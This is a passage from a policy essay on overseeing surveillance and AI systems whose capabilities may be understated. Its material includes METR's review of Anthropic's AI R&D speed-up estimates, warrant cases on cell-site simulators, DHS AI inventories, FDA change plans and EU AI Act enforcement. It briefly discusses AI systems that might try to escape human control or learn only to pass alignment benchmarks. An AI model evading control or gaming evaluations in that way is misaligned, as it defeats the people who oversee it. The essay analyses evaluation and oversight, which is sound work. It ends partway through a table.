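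The project found a gap between what Anthropic had told the public and what it had written privately. The public version of its August report described a large speed-up from AI that had not reached a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

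Both statements can be true, and the difference between them is small compared with the uncertainty. Most of the METR team put the speed-up in October at about two, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Still, the public statement gave readers more confidence in an upper limit than the company itself had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company just below a threshold has an obvious reason to prefer describing the speed-up as "less than two".

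According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, so the public cannot check it. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. That is a good rule, and a better one than the FBI imposed on the Baltimore police, but a regulator that can approve or refuse a system should see the unredacted evidence.

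### Pre-release access in the United States

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 asking companies to give the US government access to "covered frontier models" for up to thirty days before their release, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. The order states that it creates no mandatory licence or pre-clearance. Just Security, a law and policy site, pointed out that the order could not lawfully have created either without a statute, and the order cited none.

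Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval at the end of June. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, similarly concluded that the system as a whole is formally voluntary but works like licensing in practice.

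The administration reportedly finalised its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October Conner listed what was still unclear, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether companies may also share models with foreign governments. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the tests could help a developer prepare its model to pass them. There is less reason to hide the definition of a covered model. Outsiders cannot currently tell whether that definition depends on what the developer reports about the model's capabilities. If it does, a developer could avoid testing by understating them.

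A company that refuses METR access loses some credibility, whereas a company that refuses the government access may be unable to release its model. That leverage should make companies more willing to answer the government's questions, but officials still have to work out which questions to ask and what to conclude when a model fails a test.

### Time, expertise and independence

Thirty days is far more time than Utah's judges spent on a warrant or Berkeley's board had for a contract. It would be enough to run a few thousand automated trials. Developing tasks hard enough to challenge a new model takes longer, as METR found with Mythos 5, and so does learning how to get an unfamiliar system to perform at its best. If the developer improves the model during the thirty days, the testers may also have tested a version that nobody will use.

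Expertise is scarce partly because the science is young. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. On this view, it is too early to talk of "auditing", because an auditor needs a standard and a clear claim to compare with it. This objection is weaker for simpler claims. A competent technician could find out in a morning whether camera software can search for a person by clothing.

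The people who understand a system best often work for its developer or hope to. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, and accepted that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. That is a sensible minimum, but the company still chooses whom to invite and can decline requests for information. Huo's report for NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), found many questions about the field's independence as well as its science. The FISC's arrangement protects independence better, because the court chooses its amici and the government cannot dismiss one for being difficult.

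A city board will not have METR's staff or a month of privileged access, but it does not need them for most purchases. It could choose its own technician, charge the applicant a fixed fee and require the vendor to provide an administrator's account. The technician would first check the list of functions on the disclosure form, which is quick and directly addresses understatement. Measuring how often a block fails is slower, so the technician could do that only for the functions that worry the board most.

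The board should also ask for the version number. If the vendor can update the software freely, the technician's report could be out of date within a week.

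## Setting conditions and checking the system after approval

A technician can test only the version of a system that exists on the day of the test, but an approval may last for years. An oversight body can account for this by approving only part of what the applicant wants, or by limiting how long the approval lasts. It then needs a way to check whether the applicant keeps to the terms.

### Choices between yes and no

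Refusing an application and inviting a new one makes most sense when the oversight body lacks facts that the applicant could supply. In June 2026 federal agents asked a magistrate judge for a warrant to run a cell-site simulator in Akron, Ohio, around the clock for up to 30 days. They knew who their suspect was but not which phones the suspect used, so they planned to collect phone identifiers around five places the suspect visited and see which ones appeared at all five. The agents had shown probable cause to believe that the suspect was using unknown phones in criminal activity, according to Techdirt's *Court Shuts Down Federal Officers Who Wanted To Run A Stingray Device* (2026).

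The judge still refused, finding the request overbroad. The five places were close to a university, a hospital, shops and restaurants. This Week in Security's *U.S. judge denied feds a month-long warrant to snoop on the phones* (2026) reported that the agents had not told the judge how large an area the simulator would cover or how many people's phones it would pick up. A second application could supply both figures and ask for fewer hours.

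Sometimes a fuller account from the applicant doesn't change the decision. In February 2025 a magistrate judge in Mississippi refused to let the government collect location records from phone masts near a series of gang crimes. Arnold & Porter's *Signal Lost Mississippi Federal Court Declares Tower Dump Warrants Unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the government applied again that June, but a federal court eventually declared such warrants unconstitutional. Because these warrants don't target a particular phone, they mostly produce records about people with no connection to any crime. An oversight body with this kind of objection should say so plainly instead of asking for more detail.

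Approving only named functions works well when the oversight body understands and accepts some parts of a system and somebody can lock the rest. San Diego's council, for example, could have bought the streetlights in 2016 and left the video for a later vote. This option works less well when one function has many uses, such as a search box that an officer can use to look for a van or a person.

A fixed-term approval is better than an open-ended one when a system's present use is clear but the system will probably change. When the term ends, the applicant has to explain what is different, whereas under an open-ended approval the oversight body has to notice the change itself.

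A limited trial is appropriate when nobody can judge the system without using it, for example because its error rate depends on local streets and weather. The approval should set an end date, a maximum number of cameras or users, and the results that would count as success. Without those limits, calling a system a "pilot" can be another way of making it sound smaller than it is.

US federal agencies must take precautions with "high-impact" AI, such as testing it before use and assessing its effects. The White House budget office exempts pilots that are limited in scale and duration and meet other requirements, so an agency could try to avoid the precautions by calling a system in full use a pilot. A licence-plate tool used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) raises this concern. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, had said that the tool became operational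 in September 2025. In July 2026 the department's public list of AI systems showed the tool as a pilot again, and the entries on safeguards, which had all read "in-progress", were gone, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). ICE may have cut back its use of the tool, but it gave no reason for the change.

### Writing an approval that covers only what the applicant described

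If a board approves "updated licence-plate reader software", it arguably approves whatever the product does now and whatever the vendor adds later. A safer approval lists the permitted functions and forbids everything else. It should describe each function by what the user enters and what the system returns, such as "an officer enters a plate number and receives images of that plate", because vendors can change product names.

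The forbidden functions also need a technical block that the department cannot remove. If the vendor can remove it, the ban depends on the vendor, which is risky given what happened in Mountain View. Leaving the functions out of the city's version avoids this problem, though a vendor may charge for a special version or refuse to make one.

The approval should set a deadline for deleting data about bystanders. Techdirt noted that the Akron agents promised to delete irrelevant data but did not say when. The approval should also require a record of each deletion, since an auditor cannot otherwise tell deleted data from moved data. Defendants may need some of this material, so a court should be able to order the police to keep it past the deadline.

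Usage logs should record which function ran as well as what the user typed. FBI agents started searches about Americans by clicking on a name in a filter, and the Justice Department later had no records showing whether those searches followed the rules.

Finally, the approval should name the changes that require a new application, including a new function, a new group of users, a connection to another system and a new kind of data. For example, one surveillance company plans to add sensors to its plate readers that would collect identifiers from phones, smartwatches and other Bluetooth devices in passing cars, according to a 404 Media report quoted in Techdirt's *stingray* archive. Police could then use a plate reader to identify a car's passengers.

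### Change plans for software updates

If a board required a new application for every update, it would have little time for other work, and departments would put off useful repairs. Medical regulators have the same problem with AI devices, which makers may want to retrain regularly. The FDA deals with it through predetermined change control plans. The maker describes its planned changes in the original application and, if the FDA authorises the plan, can make them without a new submission for each one.

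The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides a plan into three parts. In the first, the maker describes the specific changes it intends to make. In the second, it explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, including how it will handle data, retrain the model and measure performance. In the third, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks. The FDA first raised the idea in a 2019 discussion paper and issued final guidance in December 2024, which it has since updated. It describes the guidance as recommendations, so makers can use another approach if it satisfies the law.

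For example, the maker of software that examines skin lesions might plan to retrain it on new images and release the new version only if it beat the old one on an agreed test. The planned changes must keep the device within its intended use. The guidance also covers when a change still requires a new submission and includes a flowchart for deciding, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

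A camera vendor could use such a plan for security fixes, faster searches and better reading of dirty plates. But the FDA's limit would be too loose for a city, because an update that added searches for people on foot could still serve the purpose of finding "vehicles linked to serious crimes". The city's plan should instead limit each update to the list of permitted functions.

Checks after approval should also cover things the software is not supposed to do. Suppose the vendor replaces its image model with one that reads number plates better at night. The new model may also recognise clothing, even though nobody wanted it to. A test of plate reading would show only the improvement, so the vendor should also have to try forbidden searches, such as searches by clothing, and report the results.

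The maker judges first whether an update fits its plan, which gives it some room to describe a new capability as an improvement. A city could require two weeks' notice of each update so that its technician had time to object. For urgent security fixes, the maker would give notice afterwards.

### How a gap between description and use comes to light

An oversight body has several possible sources of information after approval, and each has blind spots.

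| Source | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Use logs | Who used which function, when and on what | Functions the software does not record, and false reasons for a search |
| Audits | Missing approvals, deletions or policies | Anything outside the sample or the rules under audit |
| Incident reports | Faults and breaches that the operator notices and admits | Misuse that the operator considers normal |
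| Inspectors general | Internal records that outsiders cannot easily get | Current problems, since reports may come years later |
| Litigants | Contracts, emails and sworn testimony | Uses that nobody knows about or has grounds to challenge |
| Journalists | Differences between public claims, sales material and practice | Sealed records, and places with few reporters |
| Staff | Informal habits and what people really use a tool for | Practices they think are permitted, or are afraid to report |

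Logs are the most useful starting point because auditors, inspectors and sometimes reporters work from them. 404 Media, for example, found from search records that police were using Flock's cameras to look for people. But logs only help if they identify the user and somebody reads them.

DHS agencies failed on both counts when they bought phone-location data from commercial brokers. In a March 2026 letter, Wyden (2026) and dozens of other members of Congress summarised the 2023 findings of the department's inspector general. Employees shared accounts and passwords, and supervisors never asked for or reviewed the audit logs. One employee used the data to track coworkers. ICE officials also tried to avoid privacy requirements by calling the data "anonymized".

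Lawsuits can sometimes reveal AI tools that an agency has left off its public inventory. According to the law and policy site Lawfare, records that three advocacy groups obtained through a lawsuit show that ICE had roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. Some of the difference may come from how the department defined a tool. Even so, a reader of the inventory could not have known to ask about other tools.

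Staff are often the first to know about problems, and some AI laws now protect those who report safety concerns. For a city board, the cheapest useful arrangement is probably a log sent to someone outside the police department, a yearly audit, and an address where officers and residents can report problems in confidence.

### The 2023 audit of cell-site simulators

The DHS inspector general's audit *Secret Service and ICE Did Not Always Adhere to Statute and Policies* (2023) examined how the Secret Service and Homeland Security Investigations, ICE's investigative arm, used cell-site simulators. The audit covered investigations from 2020 and 2021, according to The Record's *Secret Service, ICE carried out illegal stingray surveillance, government watchdog says*.

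HSToday reported that agents had obtained the search warrants they needed in the cases reviewed. That is a marked improvement on the years when agents usually obtained only a pen-register order. The failures came in urgent cases, where agents had to deal with two sets of rules.

Department policy requires a warrant, and the pen-register statute separately requires a court order. The policy waives the warrant in "exigent" circumstances, such as hot pursuit of a fleeing felon. The statute lets agents start without an order only in certain emergencies, such as immediate danger of death or serious injury, and they must then apply for one within 48 hours of starting to install the device. Agents chasing a fugitive who threatened nobody might therefore not need a warrant but still need the order before they began. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, stressed that urgency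 does not excuse police from getting the order.

The agencies did not always get the court's permission to use a simulator. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2023) reports the auditors' explanations. Officials had misread the 48-hour rule, and agents who used a simulator to help another police force relied on that force to get permission. Department policy did not explain in enough detail how to comply in such cases.

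The auditors also found that the agencies could not always document a supervisor's approval or the deletion of data after an operation. Deletion is one of the main safeguards that federal policy offers judges in return for permission to use a simulator. Where the deletion record was missing, nobody could confirm that agents had deleted bystanders' data, though they may have done so. Homeland Security Investigations had used simulators in both years without the privacy assessment it was supposed to have. It got one approved in January 2022, but the auditors doubted that it had identified and reduced the risks.

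DHS accepted all six recommendations, including one that ICE introduce controls to make sure agents could tell a policy exigency from a statutory emergency. The official status page for *Secret Service and ICE Did Not Always Adhere to Statute and Policies* lists that recommendation as open, though ICE may have done some of the work without satisfying the inspector general.

### Compliance in 2025 and 2026

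The federal warrant rule for simulators is only a policy. Brookings' *ICE acquisition of surveillance technologies accelerates the loss of public trust* (2026) points out that agencies can change or disregard it, because Congress has not passed a law and, as of May 2026, no federal appeals court had decided whether the Constitution requires a warrant. It also mentions reports, which it does not treat as established, that ICE may have used simulators at protests.

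The Akron case is modest evidence that the disclosure rules can work. The agents named the device in their warrant application, so the judge could ask how far it reached. But this is one application, most of the file is sealed, and This Week in Security notes that nobody outside government knows how many similar warrants agents have sought or judges have granted.

DHS should have some of the figures. MuckRock's public-records request *Cell site simulator usage (DHS, ICE, CBP)* cites a department directive that requires yearly counts of how often each field office deploys a cell-site simulator, how often it does so for other agencies, and how often it does so in emergencies. Publishing those counts would reveal little about any investigation, and a sudden rise in emergency use would give an inspector something specific to investigate.

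The evidence on AI tools in immigration enforcement is less encouraging. Federal rules gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put the required precautions in place for each high-impact system or stop using it, much like a conditional approval with a deadline. ICE agents had been using Mobile Fortify, an app that compares faces and fingerprints with government records, since May 2025. As of January 2026, ICE had not finished the app's impact assessment or the plan for monitoring harm, and had no fail-safe or appeal process, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

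DHS published its updated inventory in July, months after the deadline, with most of the missing entries for high-impact systems filled in. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, asked what had happened to those systems between April and July. The department did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment. The agencies should have stopped using the tools after the deadline unless the precautions were already in place and only the inventory was late.

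Agencies can also avoid the conditions by deciding that a tool is not high-impact. A system counts as high-impact only if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. In January, DHS listed 51 active systems as high-impact. It listed another 46 that the rules presume to be high-impact but that officials had decided were not. One of the 46 was ELITE (Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), a Palantir tool. The department argued that its outputs were "limited to normalized address data". Even if that is accurate, an address can matter a good deal when officers are deciding where to look for someone.

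Customs and Border Protection, another DHS agency, later downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason and erased the safeguard entries it had already completed. But in July DHS moved one airport-security tool up to high-impact and supplied details of its safeguards.

ICE's purchases of location data show how a practice can return after scrutiny ends. ICE stopped buying the data in 2023, then in 2025 signed a no-bid contract that included a phone-tracking product, according to Wyden's letter. DHS had still not adopted the commercial data policy its inspector general recommended. ICE agreed to brief Wyden's office in February 2026 but cancelled the day before.

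### Conditions for the city cameras

The board in the city camera example could approve the plate reader and leave the other two functions for a separate application under its stricter category. Its conditions might read:

1. Officers may search by plate number or by a vehicle's make and colour. The department may not use any other function.
2. The vendor will remove description search and joined sightings from the city's version, or lock them so that the department cannot turn them on. The board's technician will check this before launch.
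3. The system will delete images that are not linked to a case after 30 days and record each deletion.
4. Every officer will have a separate account. The system will log every search, however the officer starts it, and every change of settings, and will send a copy to the city auditor each day.
5. The vendor may install updates that fit the agreed change plan. A new function, a new kind of data or access for another agency requires a new application.
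6. The department will report any breach within three working days.
7. The approval ends after two years unless the board votes to renew it.

Suppose somebody gets around the lock. The auditor's copy of the log might then contain these entries.

| Time | Account | Function | Input | Cameras | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14 | Officer 2217 | Plate search | 7KLM203 | 40 | Stolen car |
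| 09:29 | Administrator 3 | Settings | Description search turned on | None | Maintenance |
| 09:31 | Officer 2217 | Description search | "man in red scarf" | 212 | Stolen car |
| 09:33 | Officer 2217 | Description search | Figure selected in an image | 212 | Stolen car |

The 09:31 entry shows the search for a person. An automatic alert on the 09:29 entry could have warned the auditor two minutes earlier. At 09:33 the officer clicked on a figure without typing anything. A log of typed words would have been blank for that click, but the function column still records it. An auditor who read only the stated reasons would have seen three searches for a stolen car.

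Misuse of a permitted function is harder to find. Suppose officers run 20,000 searches a year, and five of them are one officer looking up a former partner's plate. An auditor who checks 300 entries at random has only about a 7% chance of picking at least one of the five. The auditor should also look for patterns, such as one officer repeatedly searching for the same plate under different case numbers. The same check would catch officers who pieced together a car's movements from a series of plate searches.

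### Paperwork and routine renewal

Critics of conditional approval say that conditions become mere paperwork, and the DHS inventory is good evidence for their view. In February 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the inventory contained the required information. Yet the entries include little about how well the enforcement tools work, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). In *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in October that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards. Across the federal inventory, descriptions are typically a single sentence, and few members of the public would ever come across them, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Use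 by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026).

The objection is strong against conditions that only require someone to write something down. It is weaker against conditions that require the vendor to remove a function or that send an alert to an auditor, because these still work when nobody is reading reports. Boards should probably impose fewer conditions than they are tempted to, and prefer ones that a technician can test.

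Short terms can also turn renewals into a formality, because a board with a long list of them might review each as quickly as Utah's judges review warrants. If a city has 40 surveillance tools, its board would consider 40 renewals a year with one-year terms, but only about 13 with three-year terms, and could then give each one a proper hearing. The events that trigger a new application would cover important changes between renewals.

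In a renewal application, the department should also give the board information it did not have the first time, such as how many searches led to a recovered car or an arrest, how many broke the rules, and what the vendor has changed. The technician would then repeat the original tests on the current version. The board may still usually grant renewal, and often it should, because most tools that worked acceptably for three years are worth approving for another three.

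Automatic expiry pushes the department to apply for renewal in good time, but it can also put pressure on the board to grant it. If the term runs out during a murder investigation, few members will want to vote to turn the cameras off. The original approval could deal with this by letting the department keep existing evidence for open cases but barring new searches until the board has voted.

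## What to do when an approval rested on an understatement

An audit or test may reveal that a system can do more than the oversight body knew when approving it. The body then has to decide what happens to the system, to the results it has already produced, and to whoever described it. A vendor can lock a function in an afternoon, but finding out who knew about it may take months, so the body should decide what to do about the system without waiting for that answer.

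### Finding out what was said and limiting the system

The body should first make sure that nobody deletes the records it will need, including the application, the vendor's sales material, messages between the vendor and the applicant, and the usage logs. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act, the AI Office can order a company to keep any data and documents the Office needs to assess compliance.

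Fewer records were available in *United States v. Ellis*, a federal prosecution in Oakland, California. The city's police and the FBI had each used a cell-site simulator to find Purvis Ellis in January 2013. The police purged their simulator's data when the FBI took over, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 3 Denying Motions to Suppress* (2017). Purging protects bystanders but removes evidence of what a device did. The court relied on sworn statements from police and FBI staff to find that neither device had captured calls or messages.

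Applicants can also be slow to explain themselves. Ellis's lawyers wrote in *Motion to Suppress Evidence Obtained from Stingray and for Franks Hearing* (Shapiro, Boersch and Kollios, 2017) that prosecutors ignored their questions about electronic surveillance for more than a year before admitting that agents had used a cell-site simulator. In August 2015 a prosecutor told the judge "almost definitively" that agents had not used a second one. This is the defence's account, but nobody now disputes that agents used two. An oversight body has more leverage than a defendant because it can set a deadline and suspend the approval if the applicant misses it.

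An oversight body can suspend all or part of a system without finding that anyone is to blame. If somebody can isolate the undisclosed function, the body should turn off only that function, as the Justice Department did with the FBI's participants filter. In the city camera example, the board could have the vendor lock description search and joined sightings while officers kept using the system to look for stolen cars. The body should suspend the whole system if nobody can separate the parts, or if the applicant's other statements now look unreliable.

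### Exclusion, good faith and the *Franks* hearing

American criminal courts deal with results already obtained mainly through the exclusionary rule, which normally bars prosecutors from using evidence that police found through an unconstitutional search. *State of Maryland v. Robert L. Copes, Jr* (McDonald, 2017) explains that the rule exists to deter future violations. The U.S. Supreme Court calls exclusion a "last resort" and allows it only where the deterrent effect outweighs the harm to the justice system. That harm can be serious, as when a murderer goes free because a detective filled in the wrong form.

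Under the good-faith exception, courts keep the evidence if the police behaved in an objectively reasonable way, even if the search later turns out to have been unlawful. The exception is not available in four situations:

- The officer misled the judge with information that the officer knew was false, or would have known was false but for reckless disregard for the truth.
- The judge abandoned a neutral role.
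- The application showed so little probable cause that no reasonable officer could have believed in it.
- The warrant was so plainly defective, for example in failing to say what police could search, that officers could not reasonably have thought it valid.

A defendant who believes the warrant application was dishonest can ask for a *Franks* hearing, named after the 1978 Supreme Court ruling. To get one, the defendant must make a substantial preliminary showing that the officer included a falsehood knowingly or recklessly, and that the finding of probable cause depended on it. At the hearing, the defendant must prove this on the balance of probabilities. If the defendant succeeds, the judge strikes out the false statement and decides whether the rest of the application still amounts to probable cause. If it doesn't, the warrant fails and the court excludes the evidence. Defendants in Ellis's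 part of the country can also challenge an application if the officer intentionally or recklessly left out facts needed to stop true statements from misleading the judge.

The hearing works better against lies about a suspect than against understatements about a device. If an officer invented an informant, removing the informant from the application may leave nothing to justify the search. But if an officer failed to mention a simulator, adding it to the application leaves the case against the suspect as strong as before. The judge might have limited the device's use or refused to allow it, but that matters little under a test built around probable cause.

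### *Copes* and *Andrews*

Two Maryland courts reached opposite results on nearly identical applications. In *Andrews*, the state's intermediate appeals court excluded a gun that Baltimore police had found after tracing a suspect's phone with a Hailstorm simulator. The search in *Copes* took place three months earlier. The same police department used the same kind of device, and John Haley was one of the operators in both searches.

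Detectives investigating the murder of Ina Jenkins, a 34-year-old homeless woman, hoped to find her killer by tracing a phone she had used, which was missing but still active. They applied under the pen-register law for an order covering a "Cellular Tracking Device". Phone-company records narrowed the search to the neighbourhood where someone had left her body, and the Hailstorm led detectives to an apartment building across the street. Robert Copes opened one of the doors, and the lead detective recognised him from shop videos that showed him with Jenkins shortly before her death. Later searches found her blood and a library book she had borrowed.

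The trial judge twice said the detectives had acted in good faith, but felt bound by *Andrews* and excluded the evidence. In July 2017 Maryland's highest court reversed that decision by four votes to three. McDonald, writing for the majority, asked only whether the detectives could reasonably have thought the order was enough. The court did not decide whether using the simulator was a search or whether the order was equivalent to a warrant.

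The majority found that they could. Courts disagreed about phone tracking at the time, and *Andrews* was not decided until two years later. Prosecutors and the police department's lawyers had approved the form, which detectives had used since 2007. The lead detective testified that judges had approved such applications "many, many times" and never refused one. The application also mentioned real-time tracking and initiating a signal. McDonald thought a reasonably diligent reader would understand the plan, and that the judge could have asked for technical details. The officers would not have been allowed to mislead the court in reply.

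The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The *Andrews* court considered the good-faith exception only for the later warrant to search the home, and never decided whether good faith could excuse the use of the simulator itself. The detectives in *Copes* also testified at a full hearing, whereas the hearing in *Andrews* was shorter.

In *State v. Copes*, Hotten wrote for the three dissenters that the order was defective on its face. It set no geographical limit on the Hailstorm, a device that Haley testified collected information from phones within two blocks, possibly hundreds of them. The application left out that the device would force the target phone to connect to it and make the phone unusable except for emergency calls. Haley testified in 2016 that he would have answered any questions from the judge. Hotten called this "disingenuous" because in 2014 the agreement with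 the FBI had barred officers from talking about the device.

The dissent is more persuasive on this point. The majority's reliance on past approvals is partly circular. If judges kept signing because the form contained too little information to raise doubts, their signatures are weak evidence that the form was adequate. But the detectives did not write the form or the secrecy agreement, and excluding the evidence seems unlikely to have taught them anything. By October 2014 the Maryland legislature had already corrected the category with a new law requiring probable cause before police could track a phone's location.

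### *Ellis*

In *Ellis* the police told the judge even less. Someone shot an Oakland officer on the evening of 21 January 2013, and police believed that Ellis, a suspect in another shooting the day before, was armed and somewhere in an apartment building they had surrounded. They used the simulators under the emergency provisions of the pen-register law and obtained an order the same day. Their application asked for location data from the phone company and did not mention a simulator.

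The US District Court for the Northern District of California held that tracking Ellis's phone in real time was a search, and that a pen-register order could not authorise it. Police needed a warrant based on probable cause unless an exception applied. The court still allowed the evidence for three separate reasons: there was an emergency, the officers had relied in good faith on the pen-register procedure, and they would have found Ellis in the surrounded building anyway.

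The third reason is convincing, but the first two are more debatable. At 1:05 that morning, before they turned on the first simulator, police had obtained a warrant to search three apartments, so they had been able to reach a judge. On good faith, the court pointed out that Justice Department policy did not then require a warrant and that the law was unsettled. But it also noted that in 2008 the government had obtained a warrant in the same district for a device that worked like a simulator, so someone in government had evidently thought it wise to seek one.

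The court also refused a *Franks* hearing. It reasoned that police need not specify in an application how they will carry out a search, so leaving out the simulator was neither a knowing falsehood nor a reckless omission. This reasoning protects applicants who leave out information that the law does not clearly require. A disclosure rule that names the device, like those in Washington and Illinois, removes that defence.

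### The British ruling on MI5

In January 2023, Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance by public bodies, ruled on a related failure by MI5, the domestic security service. The campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International had brought the case. MI5 could lawfully obtain data under warrants only if there were safeguards on how it kept and deleted the data. From late 2014 until 2019, it held some of this data in computer systems that did not meet those safeguards, and it was years late in properly telling the Home Secretary and the judges who oversee surveillance about the problem.

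The tribunal ruled that MI5 had held the data unlawfully. It also ruled that successive Home Secretaries had acted unlawfully by approving warrants from late 2016 without making adequate enquiries, after warnings had reached the Home Office. However, it did not quash the warrants or order MI5 to delete the data. Destroying years of intelligence could have endangered people the warrants were meant to protect.

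MI5 had understated a fault in its safeguards rather than what its tools could do, but the effect on the person approving the warrants was similar. In *Copes*, the Maryland case, the judge's silence helped the police because the judge could have asked for more, whereas in the MI5 case the minister's failure to ask made the approvals unlawful. The British approach is better suited to an oversight body that has had a warning, and would be unfair to a judge who has had none.

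### What these outcomes teach applicants

The table adds two other federal cases that McDonald compares. In both, agents had a warrant, and the parties disputed whether it covered a simulator.

| Case | What the application said | Evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rigmaiden*, Arizona, 2013 | It named a "mobile tracking device" | Kept | The phrase reasonably described the equipment |
| *Lambis*, New York, 2016 | It asked for phone-company location data and mentioned no tracking device | Excluded | The simulator went beyond the warrant |
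| *Andrews*, Maryland, 2016 | It named a "Cellular Tracking Device" under the pen-register law | Excluded | The order was not equivalent to a warrant |
| *Copes*, Maryland, 2017 | It named a "Cellular Tracking Device" under the pen-register law | Kept | Good faith |
| *Ellis*, California, 2017 | It asked for phone-company location data and mentioned no simulator | Kept | Emergency, good faith and inevitable discovery |

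A cautious police lawyer might conclude from these cases that a vague phrase is useful, because the government can point to it later even though the judge learns little from it at the time. The lawyer might also notice that saying nothing carries little risk while the law is unsettled. Good faith should become harder to claim once a court has ruled, and a Baltimore detective who reused the old form after *Andrews* would have had a much weaker excuse. But a new kind of tool raises new legal questions, and AI products change faster than appeals courts can settle them.

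Exclusion also applies only when someone is prosecuted and the defence learns about the tool. Ellis could not complain on behalf of other people whose phones the simulators had detected, and even his co-defendants had no standing to challenge the search for his phone. The FBI's secrecy agreement made full disclosure difficult in Baltimore, but the FBI lost nothing directly in either Maryland case.

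A review board cannot exclude evidence, but it can help identify cases in which a court might. In the city camera example, the board should have the auditor list every case in which officers used the undisclosed functions and send the list to prosecutors, who can tell the defendants. Where an agency has used an AI system to make decisions about benefits or permits, the equivalent is to find the affected decisions and have someone redo them without the unapproved function.

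### Reopening an exemption under Article 80

The EU AI Act has a procedure for correcting a category after a system is on sale. It applies when a provider has used Article 6(3) to exempt a system on a listed use from the high-risk rules. National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on the market, run the procedure. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 80 Procedure for Dealing with AI Systems*, a law firm's copy of the provision, sets out these steps:

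1. The authority must have "sufficient reason" to consider the system high-risk. It can look for candidates in the EU database, where providers register exempt systems.
2. It evaluates the system against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines.
3. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply with the high-risk rules by a deadline that it sets. The provider has to correct every such system it has made available in the EU.
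4. If the system is in use beyond that country, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states.
5. If the provider misses the deadline, it faces a fine, and the authority must take provisional measures to restrict, withdraw or recall the system. Other authorities and the Commission then have three months to object.
6. If the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the rules, the provider faces a fine for that as well.

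The procedure requires even an honest provider to comply, but the fine in the last step depends on the provider's purpose. Proving purpose will be difficult without internal messages, or sales material that contradicts the provider's written reasons for claiming the exemption. The first step may be harder still, because the public register no longer includes a summary of those reasons.

Article 80 also does not cover a provider that decides its system falls wholly outside the listed uses, because that provider has not relied on Article 6(3). An authority could instead use Article 79, which covers any AI system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), another law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that providers then have at most 15 working days to take corrective action. But the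 authority first needs reason to believe that the system poses such a risk, and a wrong category is not enough by itself.

The AI Office takes the place of the national authority for the systems it supervises. It can act on its own initiative or on a complaint, inspect offices and question staff. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the Office must answer within four months. The Office's power to fine lapses five years after an infringement or, if the infringement is continuing, five years after it stops.

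The European Union's amendments give the Office a new power that would be useful to any oversight body. If the Office closes a case in return for binding commitments from the company under investigation, it may reopen the case if its decision rested on "incomplete, incorrect or misleading information" from the company. It does not have to show that anyone intended to mislead. A city board could put the same clause in every approval, and could then reconsider its decision without first having to argue about whether the applicant was honest.

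### When a fine outweighs the saving

Suppose a company would save €2 million (*S*) by claiming an exemption it isn't entitled to. If *F* is the fine and *p* is the chance of being caught and fined, the company gains on average by understating what its system can do when *p* is less than *S*/*F*.

Under Article 99 of the Act, the maximum fine for breaching a provider's main duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This maximum probably also applies to deliberate misclassification, though Article 80 doesn't specify which one does. With a €15 million fine, the chance of detection must exceed 2/15, or about 13%, to deter the company. For misleading an authority in reply to a request, Article 99 sets a maximum of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. With a €7.5 million fine, the chance of detection must exceed about 27%.

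The turnover percentages change these figures a great deal. For large companies, the maximum fine is the higher of the fixed amount and the percentage, so the percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million for the first kind of fine and €750 million for the second. For small and medium-sized companies, and since July for somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the maximum is the *lower* of the two. The table assumes the same €2 million saving and the maximum fine in each case.

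| Invented company | Maximum fine for breaching main duties | Detection needed to deter | Maximum fine for misleading a regulator | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, turnover €10 billion | €300 million | 0.7% | €100 million | 2% |
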